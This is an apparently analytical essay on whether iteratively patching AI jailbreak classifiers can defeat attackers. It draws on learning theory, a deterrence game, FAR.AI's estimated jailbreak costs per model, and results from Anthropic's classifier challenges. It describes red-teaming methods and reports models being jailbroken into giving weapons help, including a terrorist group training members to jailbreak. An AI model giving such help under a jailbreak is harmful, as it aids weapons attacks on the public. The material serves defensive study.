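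Assuming a gap in the data can make the number of mistakes finite. Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025), in *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, studied simplified networks in which each neuron outputs only yes or no, and assumed that no input lies within a distance γ of any first-layer neuron's boundary. The number of mistakes is then finite, but for some networks it grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If the correct answer depends on only *k* directions in the input, the upper limit on mistakes falls to roughly (1.5/γ)^(*k*+2). With γ = 0.1, that is about 760,000 mistakes for *k* = 3 and about 130 trillion for *k* = 10. A learner might make far fewer mistakes than these upper limits.

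A safety margin moves the boundary but doesn't create such a gap. Anyone can still write prompts close to the new boundary, and attackers have a strong incentive to. Text consists of separate words and characters, so there must be some smallest gap between prompts, but it could be tiny.

### Learning from successful attacks

Much research on robust classifiers assumes that the defender can specify in advance how an attacker may alter an input, for example by changing each pixel of an image by a small amount. Nobody can specify all the ways of rewording a request. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) asked what a defender can achieve without specifying the possible alterations.

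In the version closest to a deployed classifier, the attacker knows the current classifier and alters ordinary examples to fool it. After each successful attack, the defender sees the altered example, learns its correct label and updates the classifier. Montasser and colleagues proved that the number of successful attacks against the best learner is at most the Littlestone dimension, whatever alterations the attacker can make. This holds because each successful attack is a mistake in Littlestone's game, where the best learner makes at most that many mistakes.

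Collecting more ordinary traffic doesn't always help. With *n* possible thresholds, some attacker can succeed a number of times proportional to log *n*, even if the defender knows exactly how common every unaltered prompt is. The paper proves only a much weaker lower limit for rules in general, and leaves open whether extra data would reduce the number of successful attacks on other kinds of classifier.

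A company would rather find failures before release. If it had an attack tool that found a successful alteration whenever one existed, it could run the tool on every training example, repair each failure and repeat until a full pass found no failures. If some candidate rule withstands every attack and the Littlestone dimension is finite, this procedure ends, and with enough training examples the resulting classifier is also robust on nearly all new ones.

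Real attack tools miss some attacks that would work, which makes the guarantee much narrower. The company can keep the first classifier that survives a long enough run of attacks. With the million rules from before, the learner goes through at most 20 classifiers. If one of them withstands 597 attacks in a row on randomly chosen requests, the company can be 95% confident that the same attacker would succeed less than 1% of the time. But this holds only if the attacker doesn't learn or change strategy. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might easily defeat the classifier.

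### Working through the attack surface

Littlestone's game limits the number of mistakes but not the time they take. Majumdar and Chavan estimate the time, using a simpler model that starts with *N* open attacks. In each round, testers find each attack still open with probability at least ε. Developers repair whatever the testers find before the next round, and no later update reopens it.

Under these conditions, each attack is still open after *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^*t*. The probability that at least one of the *N* attacks is still open is therefore at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. Summing this bound over all rounds gives an expected time to full coverage of at most *N*/ε rounds. These bounds hold even if the testers favour some attacks over others and change their methods as they go, provided that no open attack's chance of discovery falls below ε.

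That condition is hard to meet. If testers find at most one attack per round, ε can't exceed 1/*N* at the start, because the chances of finding *N* different attacks can't add up to more than 1. For 1,000 attacks, *N*/ε is then at least a million rounds. This limit is very loose, and the sharper sum in the same theorem gives about 7,900. But even the sharper limit grows faster than *N*, and the number of possible 100-word prompts is astronomical, so repairing prompts one at a time would take far too many rounds to be feasible.

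Patch regions can change this, as Majumdar and Chavan show with an example in which testers draw one attack at random each round. Take 1,000 attacks. When *k* of them are still open, a draw hits an open one with probability *k*/1,000, so the next repair takes 1,000/*k* rounds on average. Closing all of them takes

1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 7,485 rounds.

Now suppose the attacks form 100 families of ten, and each repair blocks a whole family. The same reasoning applies to families instead of single attacks:

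100 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 519 rounds.

That is about 14 times faster. Repairs don't have to be perfect either. If each one clears its family only half the time and failed repairs do no damage, the expected time doubles to about 1,040 rounds.

The later repairs take most of the time. When testers repair the 1,000 attacks one at a time, the first 500 take about 693 rounds, while the last one takes 1,000 rounds on average. A company whose red team's findings have fallen by half may therefore still be far from finished. Some families are also harder to find than others. If random testing takes 10,000 rounds on average to find one family, an attacker who isn't drawing at random might still go straight to it.

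Testers also have to keep searching. Suppose that their chance of finding a particular attack in round *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), perhaps because they gradually move on to other threats. Majumdar and Chavan's results imply that they still find it eventually, because these chances add up to infinity. If the chance falls faster, as 1/(*t* + 1)², they have a 50% chance of never finding it.

New attacks also become possible when a model gets longer conversations or more tools. Majumdar and Chavan prove that repair still reaches every attack eventually if each one keeps some minimum chance of discovery. Some attack may still be open at every moment, as in their reply to Vassilev. Suppose one new attack appears each round, and testers find each open attack with a 10% chance per round. An attack then stays open for ten rounds on average, so about ten are open at any time, however long the repair continues.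 Doubling the chance of discovery would halve both the average duration and the number of open attacks to about five, but the defender cannot eliminate open attacks entirely.

In this model, an incident counts as a discovery just as a red team's report does, even though it has already caused harm. The theorems are therefore less reassuring about attacks that could do great damage the first time they work. Majumdar and Chavan separately model when searching for an open attack stops being worth an attacker's effort.

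### Attackers who react to retraining

In the coverage model, repairs don't change the attack surface. In practice, attackers abandon what no longer works and try something else, so each new classifier changes the data for the next one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of this theory.

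Let θ stand for the classifier's parameters. Let *D*(θ) be the distribution of prompts that the company sees after deploying that classifier, and let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, on an example *z*. When the company retrains on the latest data, the new classifier is

θ_(*t*+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over examples *z* drawn from *D*(θ_*t*).

Whether this process settles down depends on three numbers:

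- *s* is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The shift is the average distance that the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- β limits how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, which determines where the retrained parameters end up.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A strongly curved loss holds the parameters more firmly in place.

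Perdomo and colleagues proved that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two classifiers by at most *s*β/γ. If this ratio is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable classifier, one that stays the same when the company retrains it on the data that results from deploying it. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a simple example. The classifier has a single parameter θ, every data point *z* lies at *s*θ, and the loss is −βθ*z* + γθ²/2. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that each retraining multiplies θ by *s*β/γ. If that factor is 0.5, θ falls from 1 to about 0.001 after ten rounds. If it is 1.2, θ grows from 1 to about 6.2 after ten rounds and 38 after twenty.

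For jailbreaks, the assumption about *s* is the doubtful one. A slightly stricter classifier might block a whole family of attacks, and the attackers might all switch to another family. A small change in the classifier would then cause a large jump in the data, so *s* would be very large or would not exist. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate such a jump with a classifier that predicts an outcome with a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues tested in 2004 swung back and forth in a similar way.

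Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the example that swings between 0 and 1, training on all the data so far produces the predictions 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, which approach the best possible value, 1/2. A developer can do the same by keeping old jailbreaks in the training data after attackers stop using them.

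Retraining is also more likely to converge if much of the data doesn't change in response to the classifier. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the ratio is multiplied by the share that does. If a quarter of the data stays the same, a ratio of 1.2 becomes 0.9 and retraining converges. Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to jailbreak it, so a classifier trained on ordinary traffic may well converge. But it might do so only because attacks are too small a part of the training data to affect it.

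Two more assumptions fit modern classifiers badly. The theorem needs a loss that curves upward in every direction as the parameters change, and a neural network's loss generally doesn't. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the theory in terms of a network's predictions instead of its parameters, but the data must still change smoothly as the predictions change. The theorem also assumes that the company sees the whole distribution of prompts. With a limited sample, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires a ratio below 0.5 and a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. A company that repairs its classifier after a handful of jailbreaks has far too few examples to meet that requirement.

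### Stable but bad

Even when retraining converges, the result may be a poor classifier. In Miller and colleagues' one-parameter example, the loss after the data have reacted is (γ/2 − *s*β)θ². If the ratio *s*β/γ is 0.8, retraining shrinks θ by a fifth each round, so θ converges to zero. But the coefficient of θ² is negative because *s*β is larger than γ/2, so the loss is highest at θ = 0 and retraining converges to the worst possible classifier. The same happens for every ratio between 0.5 and 1.

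Something similar could happen with jailbreaks. Suppose attackers settle on wording that many harmless users also choose, so that only one in ten such prompts is an attack. A classifier that blocks a prompt only when it is more likely than not to be an attack will let all these prompts through. Retraining on the same mixture produces the same classifier, even though every attack of this kind succeeds, and the attackers have no reason to change their wording.

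Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable classifier must be close to the best one if the data react only weakly and the loss doesn't change too steeply with the data. Miller and colleagues reply that in many settings this bound on the distance between the two is too loose to be useful. In strategic classification, the best classifier is the one a Stackelberg leader would choose after working out how everyone will respond, whereas retraining uses only people's responses to the previous classifier.

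### The conditions behind the guarantees

In Littlestone's game, the learner hears about every mistake, but a company learns of a jailbreak only if someone reports it or its own monitoring catches it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner who sees the correct answer only after predicting "yes", just as one must bite into an apple to find out whether it is bad. A company that reviews the prompts its classifier blocks, but never those it allows, is in this position, because it discovers its false positives and none of the attacks it missed. Even when one of the candidate rules is perfect, the number of mistakes over *T* prompts can then grow in proportion to √*T*, or even to *T*. An attacker could use the same jailbreak for as long as nobody noticed. Bug bounties and reviews of allowed conversations therefore matter to the theory as much as retraining does.

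The guarantees are useful only if repairs generalise. In the halving argument they do, because each mistake eliminates half of the remaining rules, which affects the verdict on many other prompts. If any set of prompts could be the harmful set, the list would have to include every possible rule, and the learner could make a mistake on every prompt. Real harmful requests have a lot in common, so this worst case is unlikely. In *CHASE* (2026), a language model's average harm score was 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after three successive cycles of attack and repair. The second drop was about 43% of the first. If that pattern continued, the score would level off near 0.08, although three points are too few to tell whether it would.

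Old repairs also have to hold. Littlestone's learner never restores a rule after eliminating it, but retraining a neural network can undo earlier repairs. Regression tests guard against this, and Majumdar and Chavan suggest adding every newly confirmed attack to them. The tests also need harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked everything would satisfy the coverage theorems. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a single failed retry is weak evidence that a jailbreak has been fixed. A jailbreak that works 10% of the time would have to fail 29 times in a row before a tester could reject that success rate with 95% confidence. Companies sometimes loosen a classifier deliberately, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards, and this could also reopen old attacks.

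The halving argument and Montasser and colleagues' limit on successful attacks both assume that some available rule classifies every prompt correctly. Without such a rule, theorists can only measure how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best available rule. Daniely and colleagues give an upper limit on these extra mistakes that grows roughly with √*T*, where *T* is the number of prompts. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) reports that no learner can guarantee fewer than √(*dT*/8) extra mistakes on average, where *d* is the Littlestone dimension. For *d* = 20 and a million prompts, that is about 1,580. As the number of prompts grows, extra mistakes continue but make up a smaller share of the total.

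For some requests, such as ambiguous questions about software flaws, there may be no right rule. *ARES* (2026) reports that automated red-teaming's discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3% after a repair to a language model. Many of the remaining failures were ambiguous, and the researchers argue that removing them would typically make the model refuse many more harmless requests. In such cases, more patching would mostly replace missed attacks with false positives.

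## The view that it is enough to make attack expensive

A flawed classifier can still protect people if jailbreaks take so much work, or stop working so soon, that attackers give up. This argument depends heavily on who the attackers are, because difficulties that deter a fraudster may do little to deter a terrorist group.

### A race to find the flaw

Majumdar and Chavan turn this idea into a Stackelberg game, in which the defender sets a level of testing and repair and the attacker then decides how much effort to spend on searching. The two then race to find the same flaw. If the defender wins, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker wins, they can use the flaw until the defender repairs it. The outcome depends on five quantities:

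- *m* is the defender's rate of discovery. If the defender takes ten days on average to find the flaw, *m* is 0.1 per day.
- μ is the rate of repair after a successful attack. If repair takes four days on average, μ is 0.25 per day.
- *v* is the value to the attacker of one day of access.
- *r* is the attacker's search productivity, meaning how much each unit of effort adds to their daily rate of discovery.
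- *c* is the cost of a unit of effort.

An attacker who spends *a* units of effort wins the race with probability *ra* / (*ra* + *m*), and a win gives 1/μ days of access on average. The attacker pays for the effort in advance, so the expected profit is

(*v*/μ) · *ra* / (*ra* + *m*) − *ca*.

Each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. If even the first small amount of effort doesn't pay, the attacker should therefore stay out. Near *a* = 0, effort raises the chance of winning by about *r*/*m* per unit, which is worth *vr*/(*m*μ) and costs *c*. So the attacker gives up when

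*m* · μ ≥ *v* · *r* / *c*.

Suppose a day of access is worth $1,000, a unit of effort costs $100 and *r* is 0.01. The right-hand side is 0.1. A defender who finds the flaw in ten days on average and repairs it in one has *m* · μ = 0.1, which is just enough to deter the attacker. If repair takes four days, the product falls to 0.025. The attacker then does best by buying ten units of effort for $1,000, and wins the race half the time. Four days of access are worth $4,000, so the attacker gains $2,000 on average and makes a profit of $1,000. To deter this attacker without speeding up repair, the defender would have to find flaws in 2.5 days on average.

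Repeated patching affects this calculation through *r*. If each repair blocks a whole family of attacks, the remaining ones may take more effort to find, which would lower *r*. Halving *r* halves the threshold, so patching can deter attackers long before it blocks every attack. But if the next jailbreak is always as easy to find as the last, *r* stays the same, and defenders can improve deterrence only by discovering or repairing jailbreaks faster.

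Attackers can spend more even when the defence is improving, so a company can't reliably judge its classifier by how much effort they put in. Suppose the defender with the four-day repair takes 40 days to find a flaw. The attacker then spends $750 and wins 75% of the time. If the defender finds flaws in ten days instead, the attacker spends $1,000 but wins only 50% of the time.

Deterrence can also cost more than it is worth. If the repair still takes four days and each day of attacker access costs the defender $10,000, Majumdar and Chavan's formulas imply that full deterrence is the defender's best choice only when each increase of 0.1 in *m* costs $5,000 or less. Between $5,000 and $10,000, the defender should buy some extra testing and accept that some attacks will succeed. Above $10,000, it should buy none. A company that counted only its own losses, and not the harm to the public, would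 buy less protection than the public needs. Its own losses can still be large, as Anthropic found when it had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a reported jailbreak.

Majumdar and Chavan's numbers are illustrative, as are the ones above. The formula is more useful for working out what would make deterrence fail than for predicting whether a particular company has achieved it.

### Harm that repair cannot undo

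Fast repair deters attackers only if they need continued access. Someone who needs a single answer has what they came for as soon as they get it. To cover this case, replace *v*/μ in the profit formula with a fixed gain *B*. The condition for deterrence becomes

*m* ≥ *B* · *r* / *c*,

and the speed of repair no longer appears in it. With the same *r* and *c* as before, an answer worth $1,000 requires the defender to find flaws in ten days on average. An answer worth $100,000 requires the defender to find them in 2.4 hours.

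A defender who followed the original model could also spend money on the wrong things. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, paying for faster repair as well as faster discovery, rather than for discovery alone, leaves the chance of a successful attack at 58% but cuts the expected time under attack by more than half. That helps if the attacker benefits from each day of using a stolen service, but not if every successful attack leaks a secret that nobody can take back.

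A single answer is probably not enough for most weapons projects. If Anthropic is right that a novice would need dozens of reliable answers over weeks or months, repairing the classifier partway through could still stop the project. Single answers matter more in software security. If a jailbroken model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program, the attacker can keep using the flaw until someone fixes the program, even if the jailbreak no longer works.

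### Determined attackers and cheaper searches

A group that wants to kill people is probably not trying to maximize expected profit. Suppose it will spend $10,000 whatever the odds. In the example above, that buys 100 units of effort and gives the group a 91% chance of winning the race against a defender who takes ten days to find flaws. To cut that chance to 10%, the defender would have to find flaws in under three hours.

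Raising the cost of attack still helps here, but it works by exhausting attackers' budgets, not by dissuading them from trying. If search became ten times less productive, an attacker spending the same $10,000 would succeed only half the time. An organised group can respond by getting better at jailbreaking. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, mentions research from Cambridge on the jihadist group Boko Haram. The group has used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and it trains members across its cells in jailbreaking.

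AI agents can also make an attacker's search more productive. If they made it ten times as productive, the threshold in the first example would rise from 0.1 to 1, and a defender that takes one day to repair a flaw would have to find each one in one day instead of ten. But the defender can use the same agents, and if its search also becomes ten times faster, the two changes cancel out. The defender may gain more, since it can test its own classifier freely, while an attacker has to send many queries that could expose the account.

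### What a jailbreak costs

The best public estimates of attack costs come from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tested four leading models in June and July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, and used software to combine them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

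They tried these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain. They tried those that succeeded at least half the time on 24 more, and those that passed that round on all 72 requests in the domain. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of those 72. This threshold is lower than the eight answers out of eight that Cunningham and colleagues required, but it is based on many more requests.

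Automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the expected harmful content. Compared with human judgement, the graders counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher than reported.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500 candidates, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert did best in the same domains as random search, which suggests that the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. A developer could therefore find many of its own weak spots with cheap automated testing.

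FAR.AI expresses the results as prices, but it calculates them in two ways. Dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For Grok in the cyber domain alone, the figure is $24. However, an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found were close variants of one another. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding a single universal jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably:

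| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

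The $14,200 figure is a statistical minimum for cases where the researchers found nothing. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such candidates would work. An attacker drawing at random would then have to try more than 330 on average. The minimum therefore depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. It can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or how much harder either is than Grok in biology.

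The lower prices are also rough, because they rest on the assumption that the attacker discards weak candidates after eight requests. An attacker who tested every candidate in full would pay between $719 and $6,200 for the same jailbreaks, about 5 to 11 times as much. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

All these prices cover only the charge for using the model. They leave out the attacker's time, the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit and the replacement of any banned accounts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that the prices measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

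For the two strongest models, the bigger limitation is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attackers because their attacks cost more to run. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a determined expert needs weeks to break the strongest models. Those weeks of labour may well cost more than $14,200, but they also mean that a model may still be breakable when no universal jailbreak has been found.

Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct either. If jailbreaking made a model less accurate, its answers would be less useful to an attacker. Researchers at ETH Zurich measured accuracy losses of up to 92% when they jailbroke a model trained to refuse maths questions. More recently, researchers at Anthropic found that the loss almost disappears in newer models, so developers shouldn't rely on this loss.

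Even rough prices show how much attack cost changes the defender's task. In the deterrence condition, *c*/*r* is the price of searching hard enough to find one flaw a day on average. FAR.AI's price can serve as a rough stand-in for it. If a day of access is again worth $1,000, a company that repairs flaws in one day has to find them in about two and a half hours to deter the attacker when the price is $102. At $14,200, it has about two weeks. Anthropic estimates that adjusting a classifier often takes 1 to 10 days, so a company with a $102 jailbreak has little hope of deterring anyone through faster patching alone and first has to make jailbreaks harder to find.

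### Moving to another model

An attacker who can't jailbreak Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5. FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole ecosystem therefore depends greatly on the weakest advanced models available to attackers.

Because attackers can switch models, the value *v* in the condition should be the extra value of the guarded model over the attacker's next-best option. If a weaker classifier guards an equally useful model, *v* is close to zero, and almost any safeguard will make the attacker switch. The company can then truthfully report that it deterred the attack, although the attacker got the same help from a competitor. A strong classifier protects the public only to the extent that its model can do things that models that are easier to attack can't.

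Models with downloadable weights are the hardest part of this problem. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that developers can't patch copies already downloaded. For those copies μ is zero, so no amount of testing satisfies the deterrence condition. Open-weight models are also easier to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies put the difference at 15 times, and Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

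Strong classifiers can still be useful. If a new model can find software flaws that no open-weight model can, guarding it gives the software's maintainers time to find and fix those flaws first. The benefit lasts until open-weight models catch up.

Developers can also leave attackers fewer alternatives by all hardening the same domain. This seems to have partly happened in biology, where even the two weaker models in the table of prices withstood every attack. Gleave thinks this is because most developers started with biology, and because harmful requests are easier to separate from harmless ones there than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge also has industrial uses. But he expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

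### Grading a jailbreak by what it gives the attacker

Anthropic's draft scale for triaging jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, applies similar reasoning. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
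- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks it works on. A jailbreak that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from a known jailbreak to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work can score zero.

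Of the four axes, capability gain and breadth raise the value of an attack, while ease of weaponization and discoverability reduce the effort it requires. The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. These exceptions cover irreversible harm and the speed of repair, which the axes don't directly measure.

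The scale also accounts for an attacker's alternatives to the jailbreak. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

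This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, since blocking something that attackers can easily get elsewhere does little good. But a jailbreak's grade can also fall because open-weight models have become more dangerous. A company's average severity score might therefore fall because its safeguards improved or because its competitors became more capable. Scores can also rise suddenly, since a secret jailbreak becomes easy to obtain when someone posts it online.

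### Is ten hours of work enough?

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) discusses Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of its models, which he helped rewrite. He calls the company's resistance to jailbreaks a partial success, but is unsure whether it was worth the effort. A commenter on the post was more dismissive, estimating that someone could jailbreak basically any model with roughly ten hours of work. That is a tiny part of the time it takes to build a biological weapon, and would add only 1% to a project that otherwise took 1,000 hours.

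Other commenters disputed the estimate. The example behind it involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's strongest classifiers didn't cover at the time. A researcher added that a general method for getting past the biology filters, which Anthropic has since patched, had taken about 40 hours to find. Those 40 hours would still add only 4% to a 1,000-hour project.

Hours may be the wrong measure, however. Karnofsky describes the danger these classifiers address as AI "assisting novices" with chemical and biological weapons, but the estimates come from skilled jailbreakers. A novice might still fail after 400 hours. Someone who can't write a jailbreak or tell a correct answer from a wrong one may give up on a project that has become only slightly harder for an expert. This is a good reason to think safeguards reduce the number of people who could misuse a model, though they offer little protection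 against a well-trained team.

Novices can also use other people's work. If one person spends $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak and shares it with 99 others, the cost is $142 per person. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the ingredients of some successful jailbreaks were on public forums and in code repositories, where someone could find them in about fifteen minutes.

But sharing a jailbreak makes it easier for the company to discover. In terms of the race, sharing reduces the effort attackers need and raises *m* and μ. Attackers therefore have a reason to keep a good jailbreak secret, as hackers do with software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. This helps more against scattered amateurs, who depend on public jailbreaks, than against a group like Boko Haram, which can pass a jailbreak between its members without posting it anywhere.

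Companies could raise *m* cheaply by making jailbreaks easier to report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. When a researcher finds a jailbreak and doesn't report it, attackers have more time to find it too.

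After a decade of work on attacks of this kind, much of it spent arguing that attackers had the advantage, Gleave now thinks defenders can have it when the attacker needs detailed help over a long conversation. To give that help, the model has to understand the harmful goal and keep working towards it for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it. He is less hopeful about requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, such as writing low-level software, where there may be nothing suspicious for a monitor to detect.

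No one has settled how difficult a jailbreak needs to be. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report sets the goal of being robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, but acknowledges that a precise or numerical target is difficult to give. One reason is that nobody yet knows how likely AI is to help someone obtain and use a weapon, and without that estimate a company can't work out how much deterrence is worth paying for.

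## What happened when classifiers were attacked and repaired, 2025 to 2026

The three views predict different results when a company repairs its classifier and people attack the new version. If the attacker always wins, the new version should take about as much effort to break as the old one. If repair converges, successful attacks should become steadily rarer, and not only because the classifier refuses more requests. If making attacks harder is enough, people may keep finding jailbreaks for years, but each one should take more time, skill or money than most attackers will commit.

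Researchers and companies have published enough results since 2024 to check these predictions roughly. Much depends on whether a repair also blocks attacks that differ from the one that prompted it.

### Repairs based on a single example

In 2024, Peng and colleagues compared five ways of repairing a system after a few successful attacks. Attackers had already publicly broken one of the best defences of the time within hours of its release. The study used six attack strategies, each in an original and an altered version, against three language models that shared the same input classifier.

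Retraining the classifier worked best. It produced the reductions described earlier, more than 240-fold for the original versions and more than 15-fold for the altered ones.

In another method, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the observed attack and its likely variants. From a single example, these patterns cut the success of the original versions more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the retrained classifier, which blocked most of each family. The size of a patch region therefore depends on how the company makes the repair, as well as on the attack. Pattern matching is close to the one-jailbreak-at-a-time patching that pessimists criticise, and it generalised poorly, as they would expect.

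Retraining also worked better when the language model wrote more variants of each example. This helps defenders, because they can produce thousands of variants without waiting for another attack.

The test favoured the defender in other ways too. Peng and colleagues assumed that the company would recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. Every strategy tested had also supplied an example for the repair, so the results can't show how the classifier would handle a new strategy. They support the view that repair can converge within a family of attacks, but don't show how many families there are.

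### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first large test was of the prototype that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 of them actively took part. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

The attackers submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five. Even when they pooled each person's reports, the best attacker reached six.

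Only four reports got a useful answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. The result of a test that requires all ten answers therefore depends heavily on the hardest one or two questions. The highest-scoring reports also did well in large part because the automated grader gave points to long answers full of loosely related detail, so the attackers probably obtained less harmful information than their scores suggest.

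This prototype refused far too many harmless requests for Anthropic to offer it to customers. The researchers then trained new classifiers with many more harmless examples and reset the thresholds. This cut the extra refusals to 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations they sampled. The new system increased the computation required by 23.7%.

The researchers tested the new system on 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts built from techniques left out of its training. The success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to less than 5% with them. This is better evidence of generalisation than Peng and colleagues' tests on altered versions, because the techniques themselves were new to the classifiers. But nobody designed these attacks by studying the finished system.

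In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get past a version of its classifiers for a week. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the people who tried, 339 got past at least the first question, and together they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

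The numbers don't support the conclusion that the strict prototype was strong and the public version weak. If both systems had been equally strong, and attackers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, attackers would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The questions also differed, and participants in the public challenge could check each answer against an automated grader, which a real attacker would not have.

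Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the week, so the challenge tested a fixed defence. The result shows that a large enough crowd can find a jailbreak, which every view accepts. The amount of work involved fits the cost view better. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that each of the four successful participants needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even those who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. If every further answer took that long, a project that needed 30 answers would take an attacker about 90 hours, in addition to the time spent finding the jailbreak.

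The same report describes a small trial of how much a jailbreak helps a novice. Anthropic asked 24 people with a scientific background but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight also had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The people with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet, even though they had an extra day because of technical problems. Those with the model without safeguards did significantly better.

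So an attacker could have paid for a working jailbreak and gained almost nothing. However, with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Anthropic also warns that other jailbreaks may not damage a model's answers as much.

### Training on early attacks to stop later ones

The safeguards report also contains a more realistic test of rapid repair. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from Sharma and colleagues' test of the prototype and divided them by date. It had a language model write variants of the attacks in the earlier half, and trained a classifier on those variants. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

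Unlike in Peng and colleagues' experiment, the attackers chose what to try next, so the later prompts better represent the attacks a company will face after a repair. The result suggests that much of what attackers try resembles what they or others tried a few weeks earlier.

Two features of the test probably made the repair look stronger than it was. The later attackers were still attacking the old classifier, so none of them had looked for weaknesses in the new one. The same person could also have contributed to both halves and kept using a favourite method. Anthropic could have removed the first problem by inviting the attackers back to attack the new classifier.

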